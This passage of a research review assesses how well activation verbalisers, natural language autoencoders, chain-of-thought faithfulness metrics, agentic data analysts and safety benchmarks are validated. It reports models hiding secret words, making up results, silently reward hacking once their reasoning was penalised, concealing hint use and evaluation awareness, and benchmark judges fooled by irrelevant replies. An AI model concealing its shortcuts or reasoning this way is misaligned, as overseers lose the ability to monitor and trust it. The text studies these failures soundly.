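A verbaliser doesn't see the input text, so it must be reading something from the activations, but that could simply be the text itself. To test whether the text can be recovered, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 the reconstructed text and the question, again without activations.

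Given text reconstructed from the activations of every token, the copy averaged 0.64 across the six categories, the same as with the original text and as LIT. It did worse than LIT on the two questions about athletes and better on the origins of foods.

A single token's activation holds less of the text. Llama 3 averaged about 0.31 on the best of these reconstructions, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, but the Patchscopes figure pools many layers and the reconstruction used only one. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one source layer and one destination layer, its average fell to about 0.10.

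The experiment shows that a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the input and then answering from its own knowledge, but not that LIT or Patchscopes works this way. Testing that requires cases where this route and reading the answer from the activations lead to different answers.

### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues therefore invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the subject model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. A verbaliser that reads information from the subject model should be able to report these facts, while one that relies on its own training can get them right only by chance.

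In the first version, the facts fitted the associations of each person's name, so guessing worked fairly well. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and an untrained model given only the text did so 36% of the time. Li and colleagues then shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new subject model on them. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the new model had learned. The verbaliser's answers were apparently based on the associations of each name.

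In another version, even the names and the answers were made up, so that guessing couldn't help. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models had learned these facts. The table gives averages over the six attributes, calculated from their results for Llama 3.

| Subject model knows the facts | Verbaliser knows the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
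| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row is a negative control. The subject model has no information about these people, so a faithful verbaliser should score zero. Both methods instead scored about as high as when the subject model had the facts. When the verbaliser itself lacked the facts, its score fell to zero.

This is evidence against the tools as well as the benchmark, but the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues checked that the subject model had learned the facts, but not that the activations they used contained much information about them. In the version with more people and fewer possible answers, a linear probe trained on such activations scored only about 0.25 on average. Guessing would score at least 0.10, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. The verbalisers may therefore have failed partly because the activations contained little information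 about the facts. This explanation doesn't apply to the last row, where the correct result was to report nothing.

The experiments also cover only two methods and models of one size. Li and colleagues still think verbalisation is promising, and suggest testing it on inputs to which the verbaliser and the subject model would respond differently. If the verbaliser's answer then moves towards the subject model's, it is probably reading the activations.

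### Secrets that the text does not contain

Newer verbalisers have done better on tests whose answers are missing from the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after those whose activations the verbaliser received. They then tested these "activation oracles" on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets.

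In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, so a reader of the text would have had to guess it. The activation oracle found the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The second test is a weaker control because its prompt contained the instructions in an encoded form that a capable reader might be able to decode.

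The oracles had never seen activations from models with this kind of extra training. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles recovered biographical facts that appeared only in the subject model's training, which LIT and Patchscopes failed to do for Li and colleagues. But outperforming other interpretability tools doesn't show that the oracles need activations. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle. The most successful prompting method started a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

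A test that uses secret words also needs a control for chance matches, since a verbaliser that often mentions the moon will sometimes be right. As a control, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often descriptions of one model's activations mention the other models' secret words.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a verbaliser that learns without questions and answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic researchers used NLAs to audit the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model before its release.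 The descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

A description might allow good reconstruction of an activation just by quoting the text that produced it, because activations depend heavily on that text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by training a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text. It explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for the natural language autoencoder (NLA) they were studying. This NLA was a variant that reads the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a serious problem yet, because the variant did about as well as the standard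 NLA on most of their other tests. But a good reconstruction score alone is weak evidence that a description reveals what the model was computing.

Their test of hidden knowledge shows how much a text-only baseline depends on the reader. They collected blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English, and removed any that gave away the answers. They then asked Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, for the blogger's age group, the book's historical period and the essayist's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

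Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen's activations contain knowledge that the model can't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen had missed. Giving the post to a stronger model would therefore work better for someone who only wants to know the blogger's age. The comparison also doesn't rule out the problem that Li and colleagues warned about. The verbaliser is itself a trained copy of Qwen, so it could have recovered parts of the text and drawn its own conclusions about the writer.

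Some of their tests are about the subject model's behaviour instead. In one, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then a final question with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answers the last one wrongly, the NLA's description has to show whether the mark misled Qwen or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Bazzani and Mossing know which is true because they also ran the question without the mark. An earlier version covered only whether the marks were on correct options, which a reader can find out from the text.

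The NLA's score on this test rose for about the first 100 steps of its ordinary training and then leveled off. None of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA improved the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt would do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this suspicion on ordinary behaviour, with no planted secrets. An automated investigator looked for surprising responses by a model and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Google's language model Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`.

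Each experiment of this kind became a prediction task. Another language model, the predictor, was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The baseline predictor had only this information, while three others could each use one additional tool: an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each latent. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less.

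None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, the difference in AUROC from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and on how much the predictor could use it, and every confidence interval included zero. Predictors from three companies gave similar results. The tools' output did change the predictors' answers, but it misled them about as often as it helped.

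The tools nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools look so much better on models with planted secrets. Training a model to hide a word makes that word active where nothing in the conversation calls for it, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually visible in the prompt, but so are many other things that could have caused it, and the auditor has to know which one did.

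Karvonen and colleagues tested whether verbalisers are useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. They took four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and asked for possible causes. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. In at least six of ten attempts at each case, each Claude model included the cause that the NLA had found among its first three guesses. The NLA therefore wasn't needed to think of these explanations, although four cases are few and picking the right guess out of three still takes evidence.

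Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do in these experiments, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The predictors also weren't allowed to change the activations, as this would have come close to running the experiment. Anyone who can edit the prompt can find out what the edit does without a verbaliser. Auditors most want a verbaliser for questions that no simple edit can check, such as whether an unspoken belief about being tested affected a model's behaviour.

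### Verbalisers in monitoring

Companies are already using these tools in such cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

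The experiments on verbalisers support that caution. A monitor can always read the transcript, so a verbaliser adds only what a good reader of the same transcript would miss. The evidence that it adds anything is best when it reports something the text doesn't mention, such as a secret word, and poor when it has to say why the model did something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly accepts that the checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such as making test prompts more realistic, show that some internal state distinguishes evaluation from real use, but argues that they don't show that this state caused the behaviour.

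Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete and kept the conversations in which it made up a result without admitting it. They looked for descriptions suggesting that the model knew the result was invented. In conversations with nothing invented, about 1% of the descriptions suggested the same thing, which would produce many false alarms in a system that checks millions of conversations.

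Replacing the activation with another can be more informative than withholding it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this while keeping the list of candidate answers fixed, and checks whether their ranking changes. A tool that relied only on the wording of the candidates would return the same ranking for both activations.

### An automated analyst with shuffled data

The same idea works for tools that analyse data instead of networks. AI agents can now take a dataset and a question, write the analysis code, run the tests and return a polished report. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent would still report an effect after they shuffled every column of a dataset separately. Shuffling keeps each column's values but destroys any relationship between columns, so a school's class size, for example,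 no longer has anything to do with its test results.

Shuffling the data withholds information and also changes the right answer. An analyst that finds a relationship in shuffled data is wrong, unlike a text-only model that names the dollar. A high score on shuffled data is therefore evidence against the analyst itself.

Rewolinski and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. Across these runs, they made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst's answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names, or telling the agent that the answer was probably yes.

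They then applied two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on the real data, $f_{\text{real}}$, with the spread on the shuffled data, $f_{\text{shuffled}}$:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\,f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers never coincide and 1 if they have the same distribution. Suppose 10% of the answers on the real data are low, 30% middling and 60% high, and the shares on the shuffled data are 60%, 30% and 10%. With only these three bands, the overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each band, 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. Rewolinski and colleagues required an overlap below 0.2.

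Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one, on Californian schools, passed only the Yes check. The agent's average answer for the schools dataset was 55.8, slightly more positive than its 53.5 for a mortgage-lending dataset that passed both checks. But the overlap was 0.28 for the schools and 0.10 for the mortgages, so the agent's "yes" about the schools was harder to tell apart from its answers to noise.

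Rewolinski and colleagues count six datasets that poorly support a positive conclusion, but for five of them the agent's average answer was "no", which may well be right. Relying on a single run is risky because at least one run on every dataset gave a positive answer. Most classifications settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more.

When the agent did find strong effects in shuffled data, Rewolinski and colleagues saw two causes in its reports. Sometimes it misunderstood statistical significance, and sometimes it ran several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value, a well-known practice among human researchers. Asking the agent how sure it was didn't help much. Its estimate of how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer correlated with the real frequency at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

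A dataset could pass the Overlap check even if the agent hasn't detected the effect in question. Shuffling every column also breaks the links among the explanatory variables, so the agent might respond differently only because the data look strange. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future work try shuffles that keep these links. The result also depends on how large an effect the user cares about. When the researchers replaced the shuffled data with data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome, the mortgage and football red-card datasets no longer passed.

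Automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, can favor answers that have nothing to do with the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues reached a win rate of 86.5% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same irrelevant reply to every question.

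## Metrics of faithful reasoning tested on cases with known answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this as a boon for safety researchers, because they can read how a model arrived at its answer. But a model that takes its answer from a hint in the prompt can still invent a derivation that never mentions the hint.

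Researchers have proposed several metrics of whether a chain of thought is faithful. Nobody knows whether a model's chain of thought on an ordinary question is faithful, so testing a metric requires cases where the answer is known. Other researchers tested saliency maps in a similar way, by planting cues.

### How the metrics work

The most common metrics measure what happens to a model's answer when researchers alter its chain of thought. Lanham and others proposed four of these in 2023.

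| Metric | What the experimenter does to the reasoning | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cuts it short and asks for the answer at once | The answer changes |
| Adding Mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Filler Tokens | Replaces it with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |

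Later versions replace the yes-or-no result with the change in the probability of the original answer. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when dots replace the reasoning, the score is 0.6.

These metrics measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model that can work out 7 × 8 without writing anything will still answer 56 when filler tokens replace its reasoning, so the Filler Tokens metric gives it a low score even if the reasoning correctly describes what it did.

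In another family of metrics, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. The result depends on how the researchers detect a mention. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 chains of thought: a keyword search, a keyword search combined with a language model, and a language model alone. Young concluded that a single figure, such as the published 39% for how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints, is not an objective property of the model.

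Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. In their experiments, many chains of thought that failed the hint test did well on other metrics, including more than half in some models. This supports their argument only if the other metrics accurately measure faithfulness.

Counterfactual edits are similar to hints. The experimenter inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation fails. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer. CC-SHAP uses SHAP to score the influence of each input word on the answer and on the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores.

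In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters, instead of editing the text, and measure the effect on the model's answer. If the answer changes, the model presumably relied on that information.

### Explanations matched to edited facts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was faithful. They made two versions of a model, one that takes Rihanna to be a researcher and one that takes her to be a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good metric $F$ should give the faithful explanation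 $u_i$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $v_i$, so they counted how often it did over $n$ pairs:

$$D(F)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[F(u_i)>F(v_i)\big].$$

The test used four kinds of question. In one, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and a model edited to treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture would also count two. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. Random scores would give 0.50.

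| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

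Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It was significantly better than chance in five of the eight tests, but was never correct in more than 61% of pairs. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, which most resemble the problems where people want to read a model's reasoning. Filler Tokens had the best result on fact-checking with Qwen and the worst with Gemma, where it usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning more faithful, cites Zaman and Srivastava for the view that Filler Tokens and Early Answering are among the most reliable metrics, and relies mainly on those two. The scores above would support that choice for fact-checking with Qwen but not with Gemma.

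Counterfactual edits scored 0.000 in all eight tests and simulatability never exceeded 0.077, but these figures make the metrics look worse than they are. Both metrics have only a few possible scores, so the two explanations nearly always tied, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Scoring each explanation by coin toss would yield only 0.25. Ties also affect the comparison between yes-or-no and graded versions of a metric. On fact-checking, Early Answering scored 0.03 in its yes-or-no form and 0.75 in its graded form, and some of that improvement must come from breaking ties.

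All these results assume that the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt rather than changing the model's parameters. They then checked whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time for the analogies, probably because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. The labels for the analogies are therefore unreliable, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on them, the highest in the table, is not evidence that it works.

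Passing this check is also fairly weak evidence. A model that has just read the claim that Rihanna is a researcher will not assign it a low probability, whether or not the model used the claim to answer.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with a method that edits the parameters. On fact-checking, Early Answering fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Filler Tokens from 0.82 to 0.46. They nevertheless report strong agreement between the two editing methods, with a correlation of 0.91 for this task. That figure depends almost entirely on simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score close to zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation is about −0.37. The best results in the table may therefore reflect how the experimenters made the edits.

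Most of the tests also used explanations that the experimenters had prepared. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for the analogies and the counting questions, it often failed to mention the edited facts.

### Expert labels

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought that four models wrote while answering questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for reasoning made up to justify an answer already chosen, and for reasoning with no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common specific sign of these faults was a skipped step, at 24% of cases.

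The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 81 and 97 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. But this was their agreement after they had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Agreement is also evidence of the labels' reliability rather than their validity. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning and that their labels rest on visible signs. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same point about human evaluation in general, which assumes that people can tell from a text whether it matches what happened inside the model.

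Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to test several metrics. One of them removes the reasoning steps one at a time. If $a$ is the model's answer, $C$ the full chain and $C\setminus s_i$ the chain without step $i$, the score for $T$ steps is

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid C)-P(a\mid C\setminus s_i)\big|.$$

A high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling unfaithful chains from faithful ones, where chance is 0.5. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read each chain without being told the right answer. The judge's results cover 1,303 chains, and the step-removal results cover 633.

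| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Step removal did worse than chance overall, so reversing its scores would have made them more accurate. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem recovers easily when a step is missing. Suppose the probability of its answer falls from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94 when the experimenter removes each of three steps. Its score, the average drop, is about 0.03. A model that can't solve the problem may depend on every line of an invented justification. If its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, it scores 0.30 and appears about ten times as faithful.

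Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the metrics. This worked because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. (Shen and colleagues' own paper gives a lower share, 204 of 389, or 52%.) Among wrong answers, where correctness can't distinguish the chains, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance at separating faithful from unfaithful reasoning, though the confidence intervals don't rule out a modest effect. Three metrics did better on right answers, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, but two of them, including step removal, reached this range only when their scores were reversed.

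The connection with wrong answers may partly come from the labels. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see whether each answer was right, and a reader who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for faults in the reasoning. They find the same pattern with a simpler label that doesn't mention correctness, but the doubt remains because the same experts supplied both labels.

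They also found an error in the dataset's documentation. Each chain has a code from 1 to 4 that shows whether its reasoning is faithful and whether its answer is right, and the documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on it would have reported the results for right answers as those for wrong ones. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

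The judge's success also needs careful interpretation, because the judge read the same text as the experts and could have noticed the same skipped steps and weak justifications. Its scores show that it can predict what expert readers will say, which is useful. But if the experts misjudged a chain because it looked bad, the judge could have scored well by making the same mistake.

Angdembay and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on the experts. They collected problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But when they asked the same problems without a hint, the models solved 59% of them. Many of the switches may therefore have been luck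 rather than an effect of the hint, so the reasoning in those chains could have been faithful.

### Tasks whose answers reveal the steps

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed, which avoids both edits and human judgement. A hypothetical example is a puzzle for which two methods give different final numbers. The number shows which method the model used, so a chain of thought that describes the other method is unfaithful.

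The benchmark contains 3,066 labelled chains from ten models on 13 tasks. Most metrics performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, while a different metric was best for single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Both required a lot of computation, and neither kept its advantage in other settings.

This is the most direct ground truth of the three because it comes from what the model did, but it is available only for tasks built to provide it. Even the best metrics didn't carry over between settings, so we can't assume the same ranking would hold for ordinary questions.

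Some of the poor results may also come from two different meanings of "faithful". The benchmark tests whether the chain correctly reports the steps that took place, while Filler Tokens and Early Answering test whether the answer depends on the written chain. A model that works out every step internally and then reports the steps accurately would be faithful in the first sense but not the second. So a metric could measure dependence well and still do badly on the benchmark. Such a metric would not measure accurate reporting, but it might still be useful to someone who wants to know whether the model needs to write its reasoning down.

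Developers of a new metric can test it on the specific kind of failure it is meant to detect. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure whether each reasoning step depends on earlier text that doesn't logically support it. They deliberately introduced such hidden dependence and report that their metric responded as intended. This positive control covers one kind of unfaithfulness and doesn't show how the metric would perform on others.

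### Training a model to score higher

If several metrics measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on three models with four to eight billion parameters. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, ranked them by one metric, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained models on six metrics. They left out tests that use planted hints because the score depends so much on how the researcher detects a mention of the hint.

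Among the four metrics that alter the reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the metrics were unrelated, and a score were as likely to rise as to fall, we would expect about 36. Training on Adding Mistakes or Paraphrasing was particularly unreliable at improving the other. Adding Mistakes rewards a model for changing its answer after an edit, while Paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore get a perfect score on Paraphrasing and fail Adding Mistakes.

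Improvements carried over more often between these metrics and the metric that erases knowledge from the model's parameters. Training on the erasure metric improved the text-based metrics in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. In the other direction, training on a metric that alters the reasoning improved the erasure score in 40 of 48 comparisons. Training on Filler Tokens produced about 83% of the gain from training directly on the erasure metric for science questions, while training on Early Answering produced only about 23% for logic questions. The largest of these average gains was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

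Sun and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness, and they recommend the erasure metric as the more dependable training target. Their results are evidence against treating the metrics as interchangeable, but support the recommendation less strongly because the experiment had no cases with known answers. Without such cases, two scores could rise together because the reasoning has become more faithful or because both metrics reward something else. When Sun and colleagues read the chains, they found that shared gains among the text-based metrics usually came from a better match between the reasoning and the final answer, but an invented justification can also match its answer perfectly.

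### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also break a measure that used to work. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that penalized reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that produced no released model. During training, features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was disappearing.

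The number of admissions $A$ depends on the number of shortcuts $H$ and on the share $s$ that the model takes silently:

$$A=H(1-s).$$

As long as $s$ stays the same, admissions rise and fall with shortcuts, so counting admissions is a reasonable way to track shortcuts. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the model mentioned about 89. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that indicate them did, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would have mentioned about 80. Admissions would have fallen by 10% while shortcuts became more common. The word count fell much further, perhaps because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

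The penalty changed $s$ because a model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training rewards both, but the second reduces the count without changing the model's behaviour.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But this compares single small runs, and larger models might respond more or less strongly. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could detect the shortcuts the model didn't mention only because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions themselves.

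## Benchmarks and safety evaluations: correlation studies, controls and outside review

Google had a second measure of its model's shortcuts, so it could tell that the model was taking them silently. But people who use a benchmark usually have only the score. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, and readers take its score as a measure of something broader, such as reasoning or honesty.

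That reading is harder to check than a saliency map. Replacing a classifier's parameters with random numbers removes everything it learned, so the experimenter knows that the map should change. But nobody knows which parameters of a language model make it honest, so nobody can remove only its honesty and rerun the test. Randomising the whole model doesn't help, because it would then produce gibberish and do badly on almost any test, whatever the test measures. Researchers have instead compared models that already differ, or trained models for which they know what a sound test should find.

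### Correlations across models

Suppose that five models take two tests of reasoning and two of honesty, with these invented scores.

| Model | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Honesty A | Honesty B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 35 | 44 | 64 |
| Q | 52 | 50 | 51 | 78 |
| R | 61 | 48 | 63 | 55 |
| S | 70 | 66 | 75 | 70 |
| T | 83 | 79 | 72 | 60 |

With $n$ models and no tied scores, Spearman's correlation simplifies to

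$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The reasoning tests rank the models in the same order except that Q and R swap places, so $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$. This is evidence of convergent validity. The two honesty tests correlate at −0.1, so they have none.

Honesty A also lacks discriminant validity, because it correlates at 0.9 and 0.8 with the reasoning tests. It probably measures something that they also measure. Honesty B correlates at only −0.3 and 0.1 with the reasoning tests, but a column of random numbers could do the same, and nothing in the table shows that Honesty B measures honesty.

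Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this kind of comparison on 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They dropped eight, four because the models' scores hardly differed and four because answer formats had distorted the rankings. Among the remaining 48, scores on benchmarks for the same capability correlated fairly well, but many pairs of safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several things that needn't be correlated.

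The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers in two ways, first by assigning each model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, the first gain should have been clearly larger than the second. The gain was much larger, at 0.062, when a benchmark of refusal was paired with one of over-refusal (declining harmless requests), because models that did well on one tended to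 do badly on the other.

Campbell and Fiske's warning that every score mixes the trait with the method also applies to benchmarks. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. Using a language model as the judge had an especially strong effect. In a regression that separated judge-scored benchmarks from all others, sharing a format predicted higher correlations (a coefficient of 0.526), while sharing a concept did not (−0.058).

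BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, may measure reasoning rather than bias. It asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. To test this, Desai and colleagues compared how strongly BBQ accuracy correlates with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. On average, the correlations with reasoning benchmarks were stronger by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). (For Honesty A in the invented table, the same calculation would give 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75.) This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

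Ren and others raised a related worry in 2024, when they found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The newer data partly support this finding. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative. But a correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is invalid, because more capable models may be safer in some respects.

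### How much of the agreement is due to size

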